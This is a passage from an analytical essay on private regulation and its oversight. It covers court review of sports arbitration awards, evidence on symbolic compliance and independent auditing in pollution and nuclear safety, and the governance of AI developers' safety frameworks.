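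American courts decide such a lawsuit afresh. In 2001 a federal appeals court considered the case of a Massachusetts man who had lost a panel decision over *corinthians.com* to the licensing company of a Brazilian football club. It held that he could ask an American court to declare his use of the name lawful, and that that court's decision would override the panel's. Two years later another appeals court gave no deference to a panel that had awarded *barcelona.com* to Barcelona's city council.

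But the policy only pauses the transfer and cannot create a right to sue. In 2015 an English judge held that the policy gave a losing registrant no separate legal claim, and that his court had no power to hear an appeal from the panel. A registrant in England therefore needs some other ground in national law. Many cases also never reach court, because litigation is likely to cost more than most addresses are worth. Still, the suspension is a protection that Pechstein lacked, because the private decision does not take effect while a judge considers the case.

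### Caster Semenya's case

In July and August 2025, two European courts required much closer review of CAS awards than Swiss law had provided. The first ruling, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025), concerned Caster Semenya, a South African runner and twice the Olympic 800 metres champion. In 2018, the world athletics federation issued new rules for women with certain differences of sex development. To enter international races between 400 metres and a mile, they had to keep their blood testosterone below 5 nanomoles per litre, first for six months and then for as long as they wished to compete. Semenya had earlier taken oral contraceptives to lower her natural level and reported serious side effects. She refused to lower it again and challenged the rules at the CAS.

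The CAS panel held a five-day hearing in 2019 and received dozens of witness and expert statements. It accepted the rules as a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to protect fair competition among women. But it had serious concerns that athletes might be unable to keep their testosterone reliably below the limit, that the evidence for including the 1,500 metres and the mile was thin, and that excluding a runner could reveal her medical condition to the public. The panel left these questions open and reserved the right to reconsider proportionality in a later case.

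The Swiss Federal Court dismissed Semenya's appeal in 2020. It accepted the facts as the CAS had found them and asked only whether the conclusion was unjustified. On the testosterone limit, it observed that the CAS had not finally endorsed the rules and might reconsider them. The court thus relied on the CAS having left a decisive question open when it also declined to answer that question, and Semenya had no other court to go to.

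The Strasbourg judges first had to decide whether Switzerland was responsible. Semenya lived in South Africa, and the federation that wrote the rules was based in Monaco. By thirteen votes to four, they held that Switzerland was not responsible for the rules' effect on her private life or for any discrimination. (A smaller panel of the court had found discrimination in 2023, by four votes to three.) But Switzerland had let her appeal to its Federal Court, and that court's handling of the appeal had to satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

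The Swiss Government argued that the Convention contains no right of appeal, and that courts around the world limit their review of international awards to public policy. Without rejecting limited review as such, the judges held by fifteen votes to two that the review in this case had not been rigorous enough. Their press release, *Violation of international athlete’s right to a fair hearing* (2025), states that the "particularly rigorous examination" applies when a governing body has imposed the CAS's exclusive jurisdiction on the athlete and the dispute concerns civil rights that domestic law treats as fundamental. Because sports bodies control both the rules and the arbitration system, the court reviewing the award has to make up for the imbalance.

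The Swiss Federal Court had fallen short of that standard on all three doubts that the CAS expressed. It had also dismissed Semenya's comparison with Matuzalem's case without examining it thoroughly, and had interpreted public policy very restrictively. Two judges disagreed that this violated Article 6.

The ruling enforces a procedural right, but it requires stricter review of substance. The Strasbourg judges decided that a court had to examine properly whether the testosterone rules were justified, without deciding that question themselves. Semenya had not claimed damages and received €80,000 for her costs. Weible, Cerqueira and Viret (2025) stress that the judgment changed little for her directly, since it did not annul the CAS award, the Swiss decision or the rules.

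### Seraing and the limits of finality

The second ruling came three weeks later from the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Royal Football Club Seraing SA v Fédération internationale de football association (FIFA)* (2025) arose from a Belgian club's unusual way of raising money. In January 2015 RFC Seraing sold 30 per cent of its "economic rights" in three players to an investment company, Doyen Sports, for €300,000. These rights entitle the holder to a share of what a club receives when, for example, it sells a player. That July Seraing sold Doyen a quarter of its rights in a fourth player for €50,000.

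FIFA had recently prohibited such deals. It fined Seraing 150,000 Swiss francs and barred the club from registering new players for four periods. Seraing argued that the prohibition broke EU law on competition and on the free movement of workers, services and capital. The CAS considered EU law and found that the prohibition restricted the movement of capital but was a proportionate way to protect the integrity of football. It shortened the registration ban to three periods and upheld the rest. The Swiss Federal Court dismissed Seraing's challenge in 2018. It held that competition law is not part of Swiss public policy and that, in any case, the club had not properly reasoned its complaint.

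Meanwhile Seraing was suing in Belgium for damages and an end to the prohibition. The Brussels appeal court refused to examine the EU law argument against FIFA because the CAS award was *res judicata* under Belgian law, meaning the parties could not litigate the matter again. It also treated the award as evidence against the club in its claim against the Belgian football association, which had not taken part in the arbitration. To win that claim, Seraing would have had to disprove the award's conclusion. Belgium's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed a CAS award to have these effects when no court inside the EU had reviewed it.

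The Court of Justice built on what it had said in the skating case about imposed arbitration. A club or player does not really agree to the CAS, because FIFA's statutes require national associations to accept it and to make leagues, clubs and players accept it too, and generally prohibit going to ordinary courts. Even if a contract contains the arbitration clause, FIFA's rules have already imposed it on everyone who works in the sport. The judges accepted that the need for uniformity can justify compulsory arbitration, but held that such arbitration cannot reduce people's ability to rely on fundamental rules of EU law.

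They then described the review that a court in a member state must be able to carry out. That court may accept the facts as the arbitrators established them, but it must check how they interpreted and applied the relevant EU public policy, and whether they put the facts into the right legal category. That policy covers competition law and the freedoms of movement that Seraing had invoked. The Court of Justice's press release, *Football* (2025), calls this review "in-depth", but it is less than a full rehearing.

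Until a court has carried out that review, an award linked to sport as an economic activity in the EU cannot be final between the parties in a member state. It cannot count as evidence for or against outsiders on that basis either. National courts therefore acquire several duties:

- They must examine the award whenever it comes before them, even if nobody has brought a direct challenge to it, and may do so without a request.
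- They must be able to ask the Court of Justice about disputed points of EU law.
- If they find a breach of competition law or free movement, they must be able to award damages and order the conduct to stop.
- They must be able to grant temporary protection before the final judgment.
- They must set aside national laws or federation rules that stand in the way.

Temporary protection may matter most. Seraing's ban covered registration periods from summer 2017 to summer 2018, so it had ended seven years before the ruling. The D.C. Circuit was also concerned that review could come too late when it stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

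The Court of Justice left the Belgian courts to decide whether FIFA's prohibition was lawful. A CAS award can become final once a court has effectively reviewed it, so the club's lawyers overstated the result when they announced, in Dupont-Hissel's *Judgment of the CJEU in the case of RFC Seraing v FIFA*, that such awards have no final effect in the EU.

### What courts and federations have done since

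The Swiss Federal Court has so far responded cautiously to the Semenya judgment. A commentary in Strasbourg Observers (2025) argued that the court would have to broaden its public policy review after that case. In December 2025 the court ruled on a CAS award about a Norwegian footballer who had left a Russian club after the invasion of Ukraine. Sportlegis' *SFT 4A_226/2025* (2026) describes the effect of the Semenya judgment in that ruling as "limited". Contract and transfer disputes will often fall outside the Strasbourg requirement, because they do not always concern fundamental rights.

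The Swiss Supreme Court annulled a CAS award in January 2026, but for a different reason. The CAS had taken a 2024 Olympic bronze medal from the American gymnast Jordan Chiles after finding that her coach had challenged her score a few seconds too late. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Swiss Supreme Court upholds request for revision of CAS arbitration award* (2026) reports that evidence discovered shortly after the award could have changed the outcome, so the court sent the case back to the CAS. On the same day, it dismissed a separate application to set the award aside. A court can reopen a case for new evidence without finding fault with the arbitrators' reasoning, but Swiss law normally allows this only within ten years, and Pechstein's hospital tests came too late.

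World Athletics, whose rules Semenya had challenged, had already tightened its testosterone limit in 2023. Three weeks after the Strasbourg ruling, it approved a genetic test for all women who wish to enter world ranking competitions. A ruling that requires better review does not stop a federation from adopting stricter rules, but it gives athletes a stronger basis for demanding a serious examination of them.

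UEFA responded to the skating judgment before *Seraing*. In 2024 it allowed some disputes about its approval of new club competitions to have their legal seat in Dublin, so that an Irish court could review the arbitral award and refer questions to the Court of Justice. The judges in *Seraing* mentioned an EU seat as an option for federations. It is probably the simplest option, because a party can challenge the award once, directly, instead of looking for a later lawsuit in which to contest it.

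### The case for finality

Federations mainly object that deeper review defeats the purpose of arbitration. Seraing lost before two FIFA committees, the CAS and the Swiss Federal Court, and could still contest the same prohibition ten years after the original contract. Sport needs results that stay fixed, because nobody can replay the matches if a court reverses a transfer ban after three seasons. New Law Journal describes the ruling as putting the effectiveness of EU law above the "cherished" principle that a final decision ends a dispute.

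The objection is strong against reopening results, but courts have other remedies. They can award damages and order a federation to change a rule while leaving past results in place, as the English judges recognised for completed takeovers. In a *Seraing* review, courts also accept the arbitrators' findings of fact and check only compliance with fundamental rules. Finality has the most moral force when a person chose the tribunal. It is unfair to tell people who had to accept the tribunal that they must live with its mistakes because they agreed to do so.

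Conflicting judgments are a harder problem. Under *Seraing*, an award's final effect in a member state depends on review by a court of that state. Without a direct challenge in the EU, a federation might therefore have to defend one award in several countries. A Belgian court could allow a transfer that an Austrian court considers forbidden. References to the Court of Justice should reduce such differences over time, but they cannot resolve a conflict between EU courts and the courts of Brazil or Japan. The 1958 New York Convention already let each country refuse to enforce a foreign award that violates its own public policy. The 2025 rulings make disagreement between countries more likely, which weakens the best argument for private rule in sport.

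Conflicting judgments also encourage forum shopping, where a party seeks the court most likely to favour it. A wealthy club can afford to compare 27 legal systems, but most athletes cannot. Federations have shopped for forums too, by choosing where to put their headquarters and tribunal, but EU law now limits what they gain from this. A federation that wants one predictable forum can choose an EU seat for its arbitration.

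Neither 2025 ruling requires judges to decide the correct testosterone limit or judge a low blow, so the remaining worry, that they know too little about sport, is unconvincing. In Semenya's case, the arbitrators had heard the specialists and identified the weak points themselves. The reviewing court needed only to ask whether their conclusion could still be justified despite those weak points. Judges deal with expert evidence of comparable difficulty in patent and medical negligence cases. They should be more hesitant where a rule involves a choice between two reasonable sporting aims, and proportionality review allows for that.

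### Procedure and substance

A court reviewing procedure examines how a private body reached its decision, while a court reviewing substance examines whether the rule or decision is itself acceptable. Few people object to procedural review, because judges know at least as much about fair hearings as federations do, and a federation that loses on procedure can hold another hearing and may reach the same result.

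Conditional autonomy needs both procedural review and some review of substance. Matuzalem had a hearing at the CAS but still faced a ban that might have lasted the rest of his career because he could not pay a debt. A court that looked only at procedure would have had no reason to object to that ban, or to the punishment of Italy's next junior water polo team. The third part of the test requires a regulator's rules to satisfy a public standard. If no court can compare the rules with that standard, anyone harmed by a bad rule depends entirely on the supervisor, which may have approved it.

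When people cannot avoid a private tribunal, a court should be able to test its decisions against fundamental rights and the public law that binds everyone, including by asking whether a restriction is proportionate. The court need not rehear every case in full, which would make a good private tribunal pointless, and it can leave the facts to arbitrators who have heard the evidence properly. The less thorough the private procedure was, the more willing a court should be to reconsider the decision, so it makes sense for a court to decide a case afresh after a domain-name panel that heard no witnesses. Companies such as Mattel, which can refuse arbitration and bargain over its terms, need much less protection. People who never accepted the private rules, such as members of the public suing an AI developer, should not have to overturn a private decision before a court will hear them.

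## When the conditions change behaviour

Supervision and court review are worthwhile only if they change how the firms under a private regulator behave. But firms can learn to adopt only the outward form of a standard, such as a signed pledge or a new committee, and carry on as before, which scholars call symbolic compliance. Pollution has been a good area in which to study this, because outsiders can measure what a factory emits and compare it with what the factory promised.

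### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose a firm cares only about money. It obeys a rule if obeying costs less than it expects to lose by disobeying. Let *C* be the yearly cost of complying, *p* the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* the fine, and *R* the value of the recognition the firm would lose, such as a licence or access to a market. The firm complies when

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

The chance of detection multiplies both losses, because a firm that nobody catches keeps its recognition too.

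In an invented example, compliance costs $2 million a year and the chance of detection is 10 per cent.

- If the only penalty is a fine of $500,000, the firm expects to lose $50,000 and breaks the rule. It would do so even if detection were certain, since the fine is a quarter of the cost of complying.
- If the firm would also lose a market worth $30 million, it expects to lose 10 per cent of $30.5 million, or $3.05 million, and complies.

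The second result is fragile. If inspectors make fewer visits and the chance of detection falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss drops to about $1.5 million and the firm goes back to breaking the rule. Much the same happens if managers see only an even chance that the regulator would shut them out of the market. They may have this doubt about a threat as drastic as ending FINRA's recognition. In the British press scheme, recognition was worth so little to the big newspapers that they never joined.

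The model leaves out a good deal. Customers and investors may punish a firm that no regulator has touched. Many managers follow rules because they believe in them, even where detection is very unlikely. Managers also rarely know the chance of detection, so they may be more or less frightened than the actual risk justifies. The model also assumes that whoever looks for breaches reports them honestly, and that a firm's misconduct harms no one else in the industry.

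### A code without sanctions

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on the forces that the model omits. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices.

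The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a persistent offender, but in the programme's first decade it expelled no member for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Defenders of the approach expected meetings between executives to embarrass lagging firms and spread better values and useful techniques.

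King and Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

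Firms that polluted more than was typical for their industry were more likely to join Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish the gap from zero, partly because that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse, but much better evidence that it did not speed up their improvement.

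The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade, but improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme, while members continued at roughly their old pace. The comparison with non-members was essential because an association that published only the industry total could have claimed a success.

Firms were not assigned to Responsible Care at random, so other explanations remain possible. Members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The programme may also have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the firms that stayed out. Toxic releases also cover only part of what the codes were meant to address. King and Lenox left out accidents because they are too rare to reveal much about a single firm.

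Their explanation is that membership can act as a "smoke screen". Once every firm has signed the same code, neighbours and regulators find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones, which benefits the careless firms most.

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. The findings therefore describe a version of the programme that the industry later replaced.

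### Promises and inspections

Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a firm that finds and reports its own violations can receive a lighter penalty. Some plants also commit to regular self-policing. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which plants keep that commitment, using records of American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

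Plants were more likely to do what they had promised when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Ruvinsky writes in *Virtue or Else* that regulators' "watchful eyes" count "more than their shaking fists". Plants with a poor record of compliance were also significantly less likely to keep their promises.

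This conflicts less than it seems to with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions. Even a large penalty deters nobody without some chance of detection, and inspections raise that chance. A plant that volunteers under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, which a promise can achieve more cheaply than a new scrubber. Or regulators may threaten the plants they already have reason to distrust, in which case the threat itself may do no harm. Records of this kind cannot fully separate the two explanations. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, so they do not recommend giving up penalties.

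Toffel and Short also found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that plants that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic substances, on average. Regulators rewarded such plants with less scrutiny. But the study found evidence of both effects only for plants with clean records, not for those with a history of problems. The plants that volunteered may also have already been improving.

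Together, the two studies suggest that inspections help make firms keep their promises to police themselves, so rewarding such a promise with fewer inspections, though natural, can undermine it. In the invented example, halving the chance of detection was enough to turn a compliant firm into an offender. An agency can reasonably inspect a firm less often after years of good results that the agency has checked for itself, but a promise alone is a poor reason to do so, especially when it comes from a firm whose conduct prompted the concern.

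### Auditors who work for the plant

Frequent inspections achieve little if the inspector has a reason to lie. The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996, when its High Court lost confidence in ordinary inspections. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator.

The system had strong formal safeguards, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. Yet plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most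 common kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many plants were probably buying reports that weren't based on a proper inspection.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. About half continued as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

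1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts at 45,000 rupees.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The agency also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system, so the researchers could measure how much auditors lied there. Duflo and colleagues report in their 2012 draft that audits under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat readings to show a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. Dishonest people were not the main problem, because auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully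 at the plants that had not hired them and did not determine their pay.

The plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. The largest reductions came from the worst water polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), the state used the new information to enforce its laws.

Chance alone decided which plants changed systems, so the trial can establish cause in a way that the American studies cannot. It shows less clearly which of the four changes produced the effect. The bonus seems to have had an effect of its own, but the evidence for that comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. The researchers also warn that their results may not hold in other countries or in sectors such as finance. The regulator in the trial could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and honest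 auditors reporting to an agency without such powers might have changed much less.

Auditors lied most about the pollutants for which a bad reading was most likely to bring a sanction. In the simple model, a firm either complies or risks detection, but a plant that chooses its own auditor can also buy a clean report. A firm that stands to lose a $30 million market would rather pay $100,000 for a clean report than $2 million to comply. Raising the penalty therefore makes the auditor's independence more important.

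### Operators who depend on each other

Pollution from one textile plant does little harm to the owner of another. In nuclear power, an accident at one plant can ruin business for all of them, as American utilities learned after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. A description of INPO on the NRC's website explains their commitment by the fact that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

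A firm may spend too little on safety even when it shares the risk of an accident with others. Suppose that an accident at any of 50 plants would cost each of their 50 owners $20 million. One owner could spend $2 million to reduce its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. That would save it an expected $200,000, so on financial grounds it would not spend the money, although the 50 owners together would save $10 million. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this kind of problem free riding. The other owners have a strong financial reason to make this one spend the money, but they can do so only if they can see what it is doing and put pressure on it.

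INPO's teams include experienced staff from other utilities, and they grade each plant. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's yearly conference where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. A poor grade can also raise a plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. In its first 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board.

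INPO does all this without legal power over its members, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, pointed out. But the NRC licenses every plant, inspects it and can impose fines. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that those companies competed less. The chemical companies in Responsible Care also had a shared reputation to protect, but an association can sometimes do that by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct.

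INPO's success is plausible but hard to prove. American plants have run more reliably since 1979, and a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own requirements after the accident. Jack Devanney, who blogs on nuclear power and rates INPO's inspectors well above the NRC's, attributes INPO's strength to a liability law that made the plants in effect insure one another. If he is right, an industry without such a law could copy INPO's inspections but lack the reason to take them seriously. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation,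 Claims Journal (2010) reported.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Others said they might join later, and one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. The NRC, meanwhile, plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This argument has some force for utilities with decades of good results, but much less for companies that have never run a reactor and have not joined INPO's programme. It also leaves out the fact that INPO's strength depends on the regulator behind it.

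### Risks too rare to count

In the evidence from pollution and nuclear power, firms' conduct improved most where someone independent of them could see what they were doing and bad results had consequences. Responsible Care had neither, and its members did not improve faster than other firms.

This is difficult to apply to rare disasters, because the absence of a disaster reveals little about how careful an operator is. Suppose a careful operator has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 3 per cent chance. The careful operator has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and the careless one about 74 per cent. A decade without an accident is therefore only weak evidence of care. Penalties also deter less. If only an accident would expose the careless firm, its chance of detection is 3 per cent a year, and it cannot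 lose more than it owns, however great the damage to others.

INPO's solution is to examine practices and smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. This works if the smaller failures have the same causes as the large ones. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators also have a commercial reason to prevent one. Many precautions against disaster bring no such saving, and a firm that takes them may fall behind its rivals.

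A repeatable test is the closest equivalent to a pollution reading for a frontier AI developer. An independent body could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities to check whether the developer reported them accurately, much as the agency in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. The trial's findings on who chooses and pays the auditor probably apply best to AI, because they concern the auditor's incentives more than the thing measured. But the agency in Gujarat had a legal limit to compare its readings with, and chemists agreed on how to take them. Repeating an AI test can confirm the developer's result without revealing the danger, if the test measures the wrong thing or the developer has set its limit too high.

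## AI developers' safety frameworks judged as private rules

AI developers set limits for themselves in their safety frameworks. The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. METR thought that good policies of this kind would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe if many companies adopted them, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

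### From threshold to release

Take one of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Applying the rule takes five steps:

1. Anthropic writes the threshold into the policy.
2. Its staff, with some help from outsiders, test whether a model has reached it.
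3. For a model that may have reached it, Anthropic applies safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and checks on customers who want an exemption from them.
4. Internal experts assess the remaining risk, and the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the model can go ahead.
5. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evidence, its reasoning and an overall assessment, leaving out passages it considers too sensitive.

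The other large developers follow much the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

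These decisions can come quickly. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Its later post *Path to Astra* put the model at the Critical level on 1 September, and AFP reported the start of a limited release two days after that. Within four weeks, OpenAI had applied its own threshold, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were good enough.

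Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing does not prove the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its models needed them.

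Defining a threshold can be as hard as testing whether a model has crossed it. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the normal pace is ninefold a year (3 × 3) and the doubled pace is 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

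Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows research down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and level progress does not suggest that this has begun. The reason is sensible, but Anthropic has a great deal of freedom if it can redefine a limit on its own products twice in four months.

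### Who decides, and who can object

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Claudia Pechstein's federation combined roles in a similar way. Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

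The Trust is the main check from outside Anthropic's management. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Both the board and the Trust must approve the report if a major reason for releasing a risky model is that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. This gives the Trust a veto in those cases. But it has no veto over amendments, so the board could remove these powers after only consulting the Trust, although the Trust can influence the board through its appointments.

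Unless the Trust requests it, external review is compulsory only if the Risk Report both covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to cross the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. So the need for a review depends partly on Anthropic's own finding. The terms of review are fairly good. Reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. Anthropic still selects them, as the plants in Gujarat selected their auditors, but the Trust must approve its choice, which makes it harder to pick a lenient one. A separate yearly third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

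At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, which then go through the same procedure. Members of the group and directors can object, but outsiders have no right to do so.

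Google DeepMind's arrangements are harder to assess. Its 2025 framework left reviews to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and the April 2026 version added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review published that year, welcomes a tighter security standard but calls the governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", and it decides when that is appropriate unless the law requires their involvement.

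All three companies have also reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* connects this provision with growing competitive pressure. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

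These arrangements are weak on the first part of the test, accountable rule-making. The people whom a bad rule could harm have no vote and no formal chance to comment. Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Even the much-criticised American horseracing regulator must first submit its rules to a public agency, which publishes them for comment.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much can depend on who writes the list of dangers. Its first framework covered AI systems that could manipulate people, up to a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because, according to OpenAI, such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, found this unconvincing because the old Critical level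 was so extreme. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation but includes a closely related danger, "harmful manipulation", among its risk tiers. OpenAI had less freedom to leave out a risk in a document written with legislators in mind than in its own rules.

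A framework's wording matters as well as its coverage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the company for a clearer structure and for covering models that it uses only internally. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, which means almost any safeguard could pass.

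### Complaints from staff

Employees are often the only people who could notice a breach. Anthropic's staff can report one anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's staff can also report violations of its framework through an internal policy.

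Employees can report only what they can see. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. In July 2026 it began sharing them with at least 200 employees instead, while the rest receive a version with few omissions. The change is understandable because the company was growing and some of the information is highly sensitive, but it leaves fewer people who can notice when a report omits something important.

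The second part of the test requires a fair tribunal, and a complaint channel falls well short of one. The company investigates itself, does not promise the complainant a hearing or reasons, and offers no appeal to anyone independent. Employees can report only breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a threshold is far too high cannot use the channel to say so. Members of the public cannot use it at all.

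Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy illustrates the problem. Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses on its page of updates. One set of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

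These were small lapses, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders would probably never have found out. It may also be right that rushing tests makes them worse. But the company wrote the rules, broke them, decided that the breaches did not matter and then relaxed two of the rules it had broken, and readers have to rely on its own account of each step.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

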